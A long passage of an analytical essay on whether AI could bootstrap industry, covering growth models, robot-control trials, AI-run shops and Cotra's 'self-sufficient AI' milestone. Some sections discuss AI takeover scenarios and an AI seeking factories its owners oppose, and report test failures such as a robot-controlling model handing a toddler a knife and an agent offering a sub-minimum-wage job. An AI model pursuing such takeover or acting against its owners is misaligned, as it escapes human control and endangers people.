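Today's economy could not grow at these rates immediately, because its industries are in the wrong proportions. Most American output is consumer goods and services, which are not used to build factories. To reach the fastest-growing mix, machinery would have to rise from 1.1 per cent of output to 17 per cent, and construction from under 5 per cent to nearly 20.

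Binder modelled the change with a simplified set of 71 industries, holding consumption at or above its present level. Machinery and metals output doubles within months, because these industries start small and can take resources from others. Energy output takes about four years to double, or between four and five with realistic construction lags and some growth in consumption. It grows more slowly because energy is already a large industry, nearly every other industry uses it, and power stations need a lot of equipment relative to their output. Energy's next doubling takes about two more years, because by then the economy is close to the right mix of industries.

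Converting existing buildings would save a few months at most, because much of the space the growing industries don't need is in housing, shops and hospitals, which people still need and which make poor factories. Reinvesting more than about 70 per cent of output would not speed up growth, because the factories that make machines cannot expand any faster.

Binder's central estimate is that, after the change, doubling times could fall to between four and eight months if producers also changed their methods. This corresponds to a growth rate of between 1 and 2 a year and requires no new inventions. Present methods suit a world in which workers are expensive and borrowing is cheap. A robot workforce needs no offices, canteens or drivers' cabs. In an economy that doubles every year, it would also be better to build a cheaper machine that wears out sooner than one that lasts thirty years, because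 the economy will soon be so much larger that the longer-lasting machine's later output hardly matters.

Some older methods would also become attractive again. A steel mill in 1947 employed more people than a modern one but needed less machinery per ton of steel, which is an advantage when robots supply cheap labour. According to the historical tables, the von Neumann rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947, as firms replaced workers with machines.

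Removing the offices and other facilities for people is the most certain of these savings, and it alone raises the rate to about 0.9 at emergency hours. The higher figures depend on several uncertain gains combined. They also assume that AI eliminates every regulatory delay, and Binder did not recalculate the effects of depletion for the new methods.

### Money, owners and governments

All these calculations assume that machines can do every job industry needs, that the owners of the economy reinvest its output in more machines, and that governments let them.

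Part of the money for automation now comes from the savings of workers, whose jobs it may eliminate. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, define "breakaway" as the point at which savings from the income of machines and AI are enough to pay for further automation. For example, suppose that continued automation costs 20 a year. Workers earn 50 and save a tenth of it, while the owners of machines earn 50 and save three tenths. The total saving is 20, but a quarter of it comes from workers. If the owners' income rises to 70, they save 21 and no longer need the workers' money. (The numbers are invented.)

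Edhan and Hellman distinguish this from machines' technical ability to copy themselves. An economy might have factories that can make more factories but lack the savings to build them, or its owners may prefer to spend their money on something else. One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy a car every other day. Another replied that arms races and grand ideological projects could absorb any amount of output, and the first answered that those were exceptions to how an economy normally runs. Binder's growth rates are upper limits on what industry can do, so they don't show how much output people would want.

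Binder argues that government rules would slow an industrial explosion but probably not stop it. An automated economy could be built almost anywhere, and a country that allowed it would soon be vastly richer than one that did not, so "Someone would say yes." This is a good argument against expecting a permanent worldwide ban, but it is less convincing for the early years, when the necessary chips come from a few suppliers whose governments can restrict exports, as the United States has done.

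The argument is also about what people would choose to build for themselves. An AI that wanted factories for purposes its owners opposed might not get the same permission, so the growth rates offer little support for the contested claim.

### Why many economists expect slower growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI, but they think growth above 10 per cent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5 per cent is more reasonable to expect. Doubling every year would mean growth of 100 per cent a year.

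The usual reason is that production has weak links, essential tasks that limit everything else. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) repeats an example from the economist Charles Jones. A desk computer today is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but the person using it is not 100 million times as productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that people still have to decide what to compute.

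Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on this. Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The symbol σ measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. Zero means no substitution is possible, and Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Cognitive tasks that AI might do account for about a third of the economy, so s is 1/3. The formula then gives a gain of less than a fifth, even if AI does those tasks infinitely well, because office work is a poor substitute for physical work such as pouring concrete.

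They then simulate a future in which automation also speeds up research, which speeds up further automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. In that scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

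Jones and Tonetti agree with Binder that full automation would bring explosive growth. They disagree about how long the last tasks would take to automate and how much those tasks would matter in the meantime. Binder replies with an example in which AI can do all but one task in twenty. Imagine 100 workers spread evenly across twenty tasks, five to each. If machines take over nineteen tasks, all 100 workers can move to the last one and do twenty times as much of it, so total output can grow twentyfold before labour runs short. If output doubled every year, this would take a little over four years, and Binder expects that AI will probably have learned the last task by then.

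Jones and Tonetti consider nearly the same case, in which 5 per cent of tasks are never automated. With σ at 0.3, their formula gives a gain of about 3.6 instead of 20. Much of the difference arises because the formula keeps the output of the remaining tasks fixed, while Binder moves the freed workers into them. Binder is right that workers would move, but they may need years of training first. An accountant cannot immediately repair a machine that makes microchips. If the remaining tasks are never automated, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti put at half a per cent a year.

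It therefore matters which tasks remain unautomated. Jones and Tonetti give the examples of running a kindergarten, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. The first two could make services very expensive and hold down GDP, but automated industry could copy itself without them. Only tasks like rewiring would restrict physical production, so physical output is a better measure of bootstrapping than GDP.

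Other economists find weak links in physical work or in checking. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if some essential physical task is impossible to automate at any price, people remain necessary even with unlimited computing. This follows from the assumption, and robot trials are the way to test whether such a task exists. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats human verification as the final weak link, so if AI did 99 per cent of the work, the remaining 1 per cent of oversight would still hold growth back. People could check less, though at some risk to themselves.

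Jones and Tonetti's model may also leave out what is new about AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that it treats new ideas as improving all tasks together, though companies would have a strong incentive to direct research at the bottlenecks. The model also omits digital workers that can multiply and AI that improves itself. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a newer model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

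Some forecasts now cover much of the range between the two camps. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), Korinek, Jones and colleagues set out three futures for the United States. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to yearly growth by 2030. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and the economy grows by 15 per cent a year. Even at that rate, the economy would take about five years to double. But that scenario automates less than half of cognitive work, while Binder assumes that all the work industry needs is automated.

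### Whether a small seed would do

Binder's calculation is the best quantitative support so far for a resource-bound version of the bootstrapping claim. It starts with the whole American economy, including its mines, power stations and chip factories, and covers about a decade after full automation. If machines can do all the work, no obvious shortage of materials or energy would prevent several doublings in that time, though the switch from oil would slow them.

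The claim that nearly any effector would be enough assumes a much smaller starting point. Exponential growth makes the size of the seed seem unimportant. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, a seed one millionth the size of the economy would catch up with it in about 23 years. In a similar calculation by Binder, investors put 0.1% of national output each year into a new automated sector, and total output still doubled in about twelve years.

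But in Binder's version, the new sector buys goods from the existing economy while it builds up its own industries. A seed that had to make everything itself would first need a working plant for each essential product, and those plants would not shrink in proportion to the seed. The equipment, buildings and public infrastructure in Binder's calculation are worth about $34 trillion. One millionth of that is $34 million, less than the price of one machine that prints the most advanced chips.

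The tables also hide such difficulties by averaging. A commenter on the first of Binder's posts suggested that making the most advanced chips might be the bottleneck, perhaps only after several doublings. Binder doubted this because chips are a small share of the equipment an economy needs, but had not investigated in detail and admitted that the problem could be hidden inside a larger industry. Even a small input can stop growth if nothing can replace it, as imported parts could for a lunar factory.

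Binder's calculation also holds technology fixed, apart from the automation itself. After ten doublings, the economy would have about a thousand times as many steel mills and power stations, but no new kinds of capability. Building a molecular assembler or a starship would still require research.

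## 2025 and 2026: What AI systems can do with robots, laboratories and hired people

Binder's growth rates are for an economy in which machines already do all the work that industry needs. Since 2025, companies and universities have tested how much of that work AI systems can do through robots, laboratory equipment and hired people. Bootstrapping requires an AI to use a supplied effector, learn to use an unfamiliar one, and build a better one. There is now plenty of evidence about using supplied effectors, a modest amount about learning to use unfamiliar ones, and almost none about building better ones.

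### Language models at the controls

Many robots that handle varied objects run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Developers train these models on recordings of people operating robots. In 2026 general-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots, began to compete with vision-language-action models. A language model typically processes the camera images, writes a short program that moves the robot, checks the result and tries again.

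Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test of language models controlling a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and factory tasks, a model practised five times and kept only the notes and programs it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded 43 times and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol 41 times.

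Success varied sharply between tasks. Astra succeeded in all 40 attempts at four of them: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart and walking to a goal, which every other model also did every time. It succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six. In 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack and no laundry in the washing machine.

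Trials with real robots are better evidence than simulations, which leave out some of the complications of physical contact. The robotics company XDOF ran 16 tasks on two-armed robots, repeating each task 30 times. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 量子位, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 per cent of the time, against 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to tie a knot in a rope and the first to unfold a T-shirt, which other models had failed to do in 143 attempts.

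The cost is still high. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model finished one in ten of the hardest tasks in another test with real robots, and each success took about half an hour and $115 of computing. Playground calculates that if the rapid progress since September lasted another year, the best model would finish about nine in ten, in about three minutes and for $12 each. At the average pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter. The faster forecast extrapolates from only three months of progress, but even the slower one would be a large improvement for one year.

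Google DeepMind tested its newest vision-language-action model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, in working Mercedes-Benz factories in Hungary and Germany, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). A humanoid robot picked loose metal brackets out of bins in the order the production line needed them and placed each in the matching container. Another AI model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96 per cent of the time.

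Google did not disclose how many attempts the robot made or how long each one took, so it is hard to compare the robot with a worker. A 4 per cent failure rate can matter a great deal on a production line. If the figure applies to each bracket, and a car needs ten, the robot would fail at least once on about a third of cars.

Google's comparison with its own earlier model is more informative. Across more than 200 tasks, success rates rose by 30 to 100 per cent, depending on the kind of task. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the new model raised the success rate from 0 to 93 per cent for closing the lid of a toolbox and from 0 to 52 per cent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush.

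### Slow reactions and unnoticed mistakes

How well a model controls a robot depends heavily on how engineers connect the two. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested language models at several levels of control, from setting the force of each motor to sending commands to a ready-made walking program. Balancing a legged robot in real time would require about 83 commands a second, but the models took 2.5 to 5 seconds to produce each one. The researchers therefore paused the simulation while the models generated each command, but still no model got a collapsed humanoid back on its feet.

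A ready-made controller removes most of this difficulty, as a small, fast program does for an AI that has to balance a stick. Better sensing also helps. When Claude Mythos Preview controlled a simulated arm directly, it completed about 6 per cent of a set of ten kitchen tasks. It completed 32 per cent after Berman and colleagues gave it a cursor that it could move over the camera image to identify objects and find out how far away they were.

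An interface can also limit what a capable model can do. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts at a difficult object-selection test when it steered a two-armed robot by camera, while conventional control software succeeded in 30 per cent. When Astra could only choose from a menu of ready-made motions, it succeeded in 25 per cent of attempts at an easier version of the test.

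*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests of GPT-6 Astra on 12 sets of tasks and 8 real-robot setups. On one simulated set, allowing ten times as many steps roughly tripled the success rate, to 81.9 per cent, because the model could detect its mistakes and try again. Extra steps did not raise success as easily on real robots, because motors have limits, safety rules apply and the world keeps changing while the model computes its next action. Some physical mistakes also can't be undone, such as breaking a glass by knocking it off a table.

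The model also often failed to recognise whether it had completed a task or which part was unfinished, a serious weakness in a system meant to work alone. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports a related result from a simulated contest. When the organisers stopped telling a model how far its movements had strayed from its commands, the average task took 58 minutes instead of 33, and its success rate fell from 90 to 80 per cent.

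A model can identify an object correctly and still grip it badly. In the same contest, one model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it properly until someone told the model to use the handles. General models beat a specialised robot model at following instructions and judging positions, but lost to it at tasks like opening doors and pouring.

Such misunderstandings can be dangerous. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put Claude models in charge of a simulated robot in situations that the models handled well when they only read about them. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen in a home. But it shows that a good written plan can go wrong when the planner misunderstands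 its physical surroundings.

### An unfamiliar robot

An agent that bootstraps will keep acquiring machines it has never used. In 2025 Anthropic tested a small version of this in Project Fetch, which asked two teams of four employees with no robotics experience to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. That team completed seven of eight tasks, while the other completed six, and it took about half as long on the tasks both completed.

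*Embodied First Exam* (2026) cites a follow-up in which Claude Opus 4.7, working without human help, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at every task the teams had completed. However, much of the work consisted of connecting to the robot, reading its sensors and writing software, which language models already do well. The people were beginners, and the robot was a popular commercial model that could already walk and that Claude had probably read about during training.

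Berman and colleagues tested AI models at steering the same kind of robot around an office. None completed a loop of the corridors. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 detected a small rubbish bin but wrongly judged it to be out of the way. The robot caught a leg in the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres.

Google's smaller robot model can learn to control a new kind of two-armed robot in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). The car-factory trial took longer to prepare. Jeff Cardenas, the chief executive of Apptronik, which makes the humanoid, said that a few weeks of extra training greatly improved the robot's performance, which dropped only slightly when it moved to the real production line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*).

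Some systems learn from their own attempts. In *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026), a language model small enough to run on local hardware operated a real robot arm. When it resumed its earlier session after the researchers rearranged the objects, it needed half as many tool calls. Williams (2026) describes in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* how an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The model produced a very good painting after five attempts.

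These results make it fairly likely that an AI could, with some practice, move between the kinds of robot people already build. They are weaker evidence that it could learn to use a machine with no manual. In the simulated contest, models without a description of the gripper's shape repeatedly had trouble working out how to position it. GPT-6 Astra also struggled to understand unfamiliar mechanisms without demonstrations.

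### A laboratory that runs without pauses for thought

An AI can run experiments through laboratory machines that are much less versatile than a humanoid. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported using GPT-5 and automated equipment to look for a cheaper way to make a protein by cell-free synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-open cells instead of living ones. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, the equipment tested them in plates of tiny wells, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round.

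After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent below the best earlier result of $698. People still handled the ingredients and improved the laboratory's procedures. The companies showed the saving for only one protein. They compared it with a published result instead of with scientists using the same equipment, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from GPT-5's choices and how much from the number of tests.

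The project is a good example of the parallel testing that Yudkowsky and Soares expect from a superintelligence. If each test took ten minutes, running all 36,000 in sequence would take 250 days. The project instead ran thousands at once, in six rounds. This worked because the tests were small, cheap and nearly identical, and because Ginkgo had already built the laboratory. Someone developing a new blast furnace could not test thousands of them at once.

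### Shops, a café and hired hands

An AI with enough money can get dexterous effectors immediately by hiring people. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, while Andon Labs' employees filled the shelves for an hourly fee.

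Claude was a poor shopkeeper. It passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave discounts to customers who talked it into them. The business's value fell from $1,000 to less than $800. Newer models with better tools for tracking costs mostly made money in a second phase later that year, although one offered someone a security guard job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

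In 2026 Andon Labs let AI agents run businesses that were open to the public. At Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco, an agent called Luna found painters and a builder to fit out the shop, interviewed applicants by telephone and chose two people to staff it. Andon Labs legally employed the two staff and guaranteed their pay, so Luna could direct their work without bearing all the consequences of running out of money.

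Another agent, which ran on Google's Gemini, managed a café in Stockholm where human baristas made the coffee. The Associated Press reported that the café took in more than $5,700 in its first few weeks, but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. Much of the money went on setup, and some went on items such as 3,000 rubber gloves and tinned tomatoes, which no dish on the menu used. The writer Gwern's bibliography, the *‘tech economics’ directory*, lists Andon Labs' own account as *Why Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview Lost Money Running Andon Café*.

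An agent that pays for its effectors has to earn more than they cost, or it will eventually lose them. The AI-run businesses show that people will readily work for an AI, which was the less certain part of this route, but also that early 2026 models handled money carelessly. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the businesses' losses are weak evidence about what the best systems could earn now.

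### The work a growing industry needs

Binder used the American input-output tables to identify the occupations a self-expanding industry would need, then used O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, to break each one into tasks. Weighted by the number of people who do it, the work divides as follows.

| Kind of work | Share of labour |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible for a remote worker | About 53 per cent |
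| Operating vehicles and other machines | 6 per cent |
| Reading instruments, measuring and inspecting | 8 per cent |
| Moving about and using the hands | 33 per cent |

A remote AI could do most of the paperwork and coordination that make up the largest group. Binder would add sensors to the machines and have an AI supply their commands, and would replace most inspection with fixed instruments or small robots with cameras. The remaining third of the work requires movement and dexterity.

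Half of this physical work takes place in factories, where engineers can arrange the building to suit the robots. Another 32 per cent is outdoor and construction work, which needs less precision but is less predictable. The remaining 18 per cent, or about 6 per cent of all the labour, is in occupations that repair, maintain and often install equipment. Binder considers this work the hardest, because breakdowns differ and the broken part may be in a cramped space.

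Binder guesses that if industry had to automate everything today, with an AGI controlling the machines, a few per cent of the work would be beyond what existing machines can do. The hardest tasks include threading floppy cables through equipment and joining connectors that nobody can see. A larger share would be possible but awkward. Binder expects engineers to avoid many of these tasks by redesigning products, for example by replacing a whole module instead of repairing it in place.

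The guess is reasonable, but it rests on Binder's own judgement of what machines could do, and Binder did not grade the construction tasks one by one. It also depends on better control than any trial has yet demonstrated. In Binder's factory, a process that works 99.9 per cent of the time is good enough if the AI notices the failures and deals with them, but noticing failures is one of the things GPT-6 Astra did badly.

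### Hands and touch

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, thinks robot hands are a bigger obstacle. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch. The skin of one hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors, and training humanoids on video leaves out nearly everything these receptors detect. Brooks describes an experiment in which a person normally took about seven seconds to pick up and light a match, but about four times as long with numbed fingertips.

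The experiment supports Brooks on speed, but the person still lit the match. Binder replies that machines don't need hands like ours for most industrial work. One of Binder's main examples is amputees who farm and weld with split-hook prostheses. They are a slightly weaker test than they seem, because the wearer opens the hook by pulling a cable with the shoulders and can feel the cable's tension. This gives the wearer some sense of force, though a much poorer one than a fingertip's.

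Remote operation is a better test, since the operator may have only camera images to work from. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset has guided 1X's NEO humanoid through folding laundry and loading a dishwasher. In the simulated humanoid test, nearly every attempt to load a dishwasher failed. The comparison is rough because the robots were different, but it suggests that robot bodies are already good enough for light household work and that control is the limitation.

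The roboticist Benjie Holson set a series of challenges that he thought were beyond current robots. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he says he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence did both with cameras and simple grippers, after people had demonstrated each task hundreds of times. Holson has since set harder challenges that robots have not yet completed.

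The evidence from robots with humanlike hands supports Brooks more strongly. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives success rates for a five-fingered hand: 36 per cent at screwing in a light bulb, 92 per cent at unscrewing one, 44 per cent at tying a rubbish bag and 40 per cent at sealing a plastic bag. Two-fingered grippers running on the same family of models scored between 74 and 90 per cent on tasks such as sorting tools and inserting parts. The tasks differed, but the results fit the view that copying the human hand is currently a harder way to automate a factory than choosing tasks that suit a gripper.

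Present humanoids will probably not match human hands soon, as Brooks argues, but Binder is probably right that industry can do without them for most tasks. Their disagreement matters most for work on hidden connectors and loose cables, where a worker relies on touch. The recordings of remote operation that Binder cites include few examples of heavy tools or forceful work, so they provide little evidence about tasks such as digging a trench or freeing a rusted bolt.

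### Building a better effector

Nearly all the progress in these trials came from better control of machines that people had designed and made. An AI can extend a robot's abilities through software alone. In *ELEVATE* (2026), an AI agent acquired new control programs after a four-legged robot with an arm failed at a task. With these programs, the real robot took objects from a rack in 18 of 20 attempts and moved them from the floor to a rack in 16 of 20. This is limited bootstrapping, because the robot gained new abilities but its motors and gripper stayed the same.

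AI systems can also design hardware. Williams recounts that OpenAI's demonstrations of GPT-6 Astra included computer models of a circuit board and a car transmission. A computer model does not prove that the transmission would survive being driven. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University developed a system that designed simple tools for a robot arm and learned to use them. The researchers tested some of the tools on a real arm after people had printed them.

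None of these trials tests the full cycle that the bootstrapping argument depends on. In a direct test, an AI with a robot arm in an ordinary workshop would have to make a better gripper, fit it and use it for something the old gripper could not do. It would then have to use the second gripper to make a third. This seems feasible with existing robots and would cost far less than a lunar factory, though the AI would still start with bought motors, metal and chips.

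## 2026: Whether AI could keep itself running without people

An AI that made its own grippers from bought motors, metal and chips would still depend on the people who supply those parts. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposed a milestone that would mark the end of this dependence. It defines AI systems as self-sufficient if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every person on Earth had died. The milestone covers the chips the AI systems run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that keep it all working.

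This is complete closure, in the NASA team's sense, for the whole industry behind AI. Unlike the lunar factory, this industry would start with the mines, factories and power stations people have already built. Reaching closure this way would prove that machines can take over the last jobs people do, but not that an AI could reach it from a single robot arm.

### What the machines would have to do

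To keep running without people, an AI would first need robots to maintain its power supply and the buildings that house its chips, and to replace whatever wore out.

The AI systems would also have to multiply. At first they could rewrite their software so that more copies fit on the same chips, but Cotra expects those savings to run out, and then they would need more hardware. Robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, print circuits on them with lithography machines, and build new data centres and power stations. Over longer periods, the AI systems would have to find new ores and energy sources, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect the grid against geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would take new science, and that chips might eventually be replaced by microscopic machines that copy themselves within hours.

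An AI that knew how to do these jobs would also need robots in place to do them. If people still ran the power stations when they died, even an AI that understood power stations perfectly might not get robots there in time. In terms of the control equation, the milestone depends on the effectors as well as the commands. Cotra considers this an advantage, because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

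### Why she prefers it to AGI

Cotra wrote the post after the policy writer Dean Ball called Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model of late 2025, basically an AGI. She disagreed, partly because the model could not yet run a vending machine at a profit, but she did not think the point was worth arguing about much. Two people can agree that an AI does "virtually all cognitive tasks" and still picture very different machines, whereas the question of whether AI would survive us is much harder to misunderstand. She suspected that many people who believe AGI has already arrived would find her forecast crazy, and she welcomed that because it exposes a real disagreement about the future.

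After this milestone, AI systems could also kill everyone and still keep running. But it is a poor signal for when to start taking precautions because, as Cotra points out, AI could take over the world before then and keep some people working for it.

Nobody can directly test whether AI is self-sufficient. Cotra expects a period in which a few people still do odd jobs throughout the industry and nobody knows how replaceable they are. A chip maker could learn something about this by keeping its staff out of one plant for a month.

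### Beyond survival

Later in 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defined three thresholds for automation, based on what a sector could produce if its people or its AI disappeared. Suppose a sector makes 100 units a year with people and AI working together. It reaches adequacy when AI alone can make anything at all, say 2 units. It reaches parity when AI alone can make more than people alone, say 40 units against 30. It reaches supremacy when AI alone can make more than 100, because people only hinder it, as they now do in chess.

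Farming has not reached even adequacy. Yields would probably fall by well over 90 per cent without machines, but they would fall to zero without people, because nobody would operate the tractors.

Adequacy is a slightly weaker condition than self-sufficiency. For example, an AI population with a million chips that last six years each would have adequacy if it could make 50,000 chips a year without people. But it would lose about 167,000 chips in the first year, and its stock would shrink towards 300,000. To be self-sufficient, it would have to make more chips than it lost.

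The last of Cotra's milestones, AI production supremacy, is supremacy in the whole chain that produces and runs AI, from power stations to chip factories. Cotra argues that this takes such a wide range of skills that people would by then be useless for practically any physical goal an outside referee could check, such as launching a spacecraft or terraforming a planet. Every country would depend on an automated military, and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to.

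That resembles the conclusion of the bootstrapping argument, but supremacy only means that AI is better than people. An AI could be better than people at terraforming and still be unable to do it.

Cotra expects AI to automate AI research first. The resulting systems would learn new skills from far less data, and the main remaining work would be installing them in enough places and building enough machines for them to control. Her critics think that last part could take decades.

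### A gap of forty years

Cotra debated the subject in Asterisk with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20 per cent.

They disagree less about intelligence than these numbers suggest. Lee had said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but he doubts it would have enough good bodies to control.

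Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots, but both debaters agree that they are not very useful. Cotra thinks this is mainly because the AI controlling them is poor, and she believes the same was true of self-driving cars. Lee thinks their hardware is also inadequate, especially their hands. He says dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it is difficult. People have done light housework by remotely controlling existing humanoids, which supports Cotra's view for jobs of that kind, but replacing a bearing inside a turbine is much harder.

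Lee also concedes that cheap, reliable robots could do most tasks even with bad hands, though the world's machines might first need bigger knobs.

### Robots that break

His second objection, about durability, is harder to answer. Lee contrasts the human body, which can work for decades and heals when it is cut, with a prototype robot that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every week would not be worth buying, however clever it was.

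How much this matters depends on how much labour each repair takes. If a robot works for M hours between breakdowns, and each repair takes r hours of robot labour, including making the parts, then repairs use r/M of the robots' total work. For a robot that runs day and night for a week between breakdowns, M is 168. An 8-hour repair would then use about 5 per cent of the robots' work, which is tolerable, and an 84-hour repair would use half. If each repair took more than 168 hours, the robots could not keep themselves going. So a fragile robot could still support a self-sufficient industry, but only if other robots could fix it quickly with parts that take little labour to make.

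Cotra gave no figures on durability, but she suggested that a superintelligence in a data centre might bypass conventional robots by directing people and machines in laboratory research to develop small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a solution, but thinks such a new technology could take decades. Cotra's proposal is close to Drexler's route, which has progressed slowly. That is a reason to side with Lee, although no superintelligence has yet tried it.

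### From thousands to hundreds of millions

Lee expects that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from the first working prototype of a robot that matched a person to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable machines. His example is Starship, a company whose robots are boxes on wheels that deliver lunch along pavements at four miles an hour. Six years before the debate, he wrote that such robots seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots still aren't everywhere, which he blames on some mixture of reliability, maintenance and thin profits.

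Brooks makes the same point about Waymo's driverless taxis, arguing that making something work at scale is "orders of magnitude harder" than making it work at first.

Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate, as people do for solar panels and batteries, if everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough and output was doubling every year. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably once mass production begins. He thought reliability was less predictable, because Waymo's software handled 99 per cent of cases ten years ago and nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent.

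In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. The total ever built would pass 100 million in early 2032 if that continued, in 2037 if output doubled every year, and in 2047 if it doubled every two years. Denain and Rivière do not trust the six-month figure, because production numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

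They also looked for what would run out first. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's speed into enough force to move a limb. The world currently makes enough of some types for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoid makers bought all of them. Denain and Rivière think that if robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. They assume that people run the factories and that robots do not yet help to build robots, so an AI in charge might do better.

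These estimates are consistent with both forecasts. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, which factories could probably supply well within her ten years. If it needs hundreds of millions, as Lee suggests, ten years is barely enough even if a good design were available now.

Wear would matter most once the expansion ended. When output doubles every year, about three quarters of all robots ever built are less than two years old, so most would still work even if each lasted only two years. After growth stopped, a fleet of 100 million robots with that lifespan would need 50 million replacements a year.

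### If every chip worker vanished

Lee's last main objection concerns tacit knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something specific, such as which settings stop a certain machine from causing a certain fault.

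Some arithmetic shows why small faults matter so much. If making a chip takes 1,000 steps and each succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, about 37 per cent of the chips work. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, only about one chip in 23,000 works. (Real factories can catch and redo some failed steps.)

Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on what the Taiwanese workers know, because automating their jobs would be profitable. She adds that an AI that met an unfamiliar problem could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

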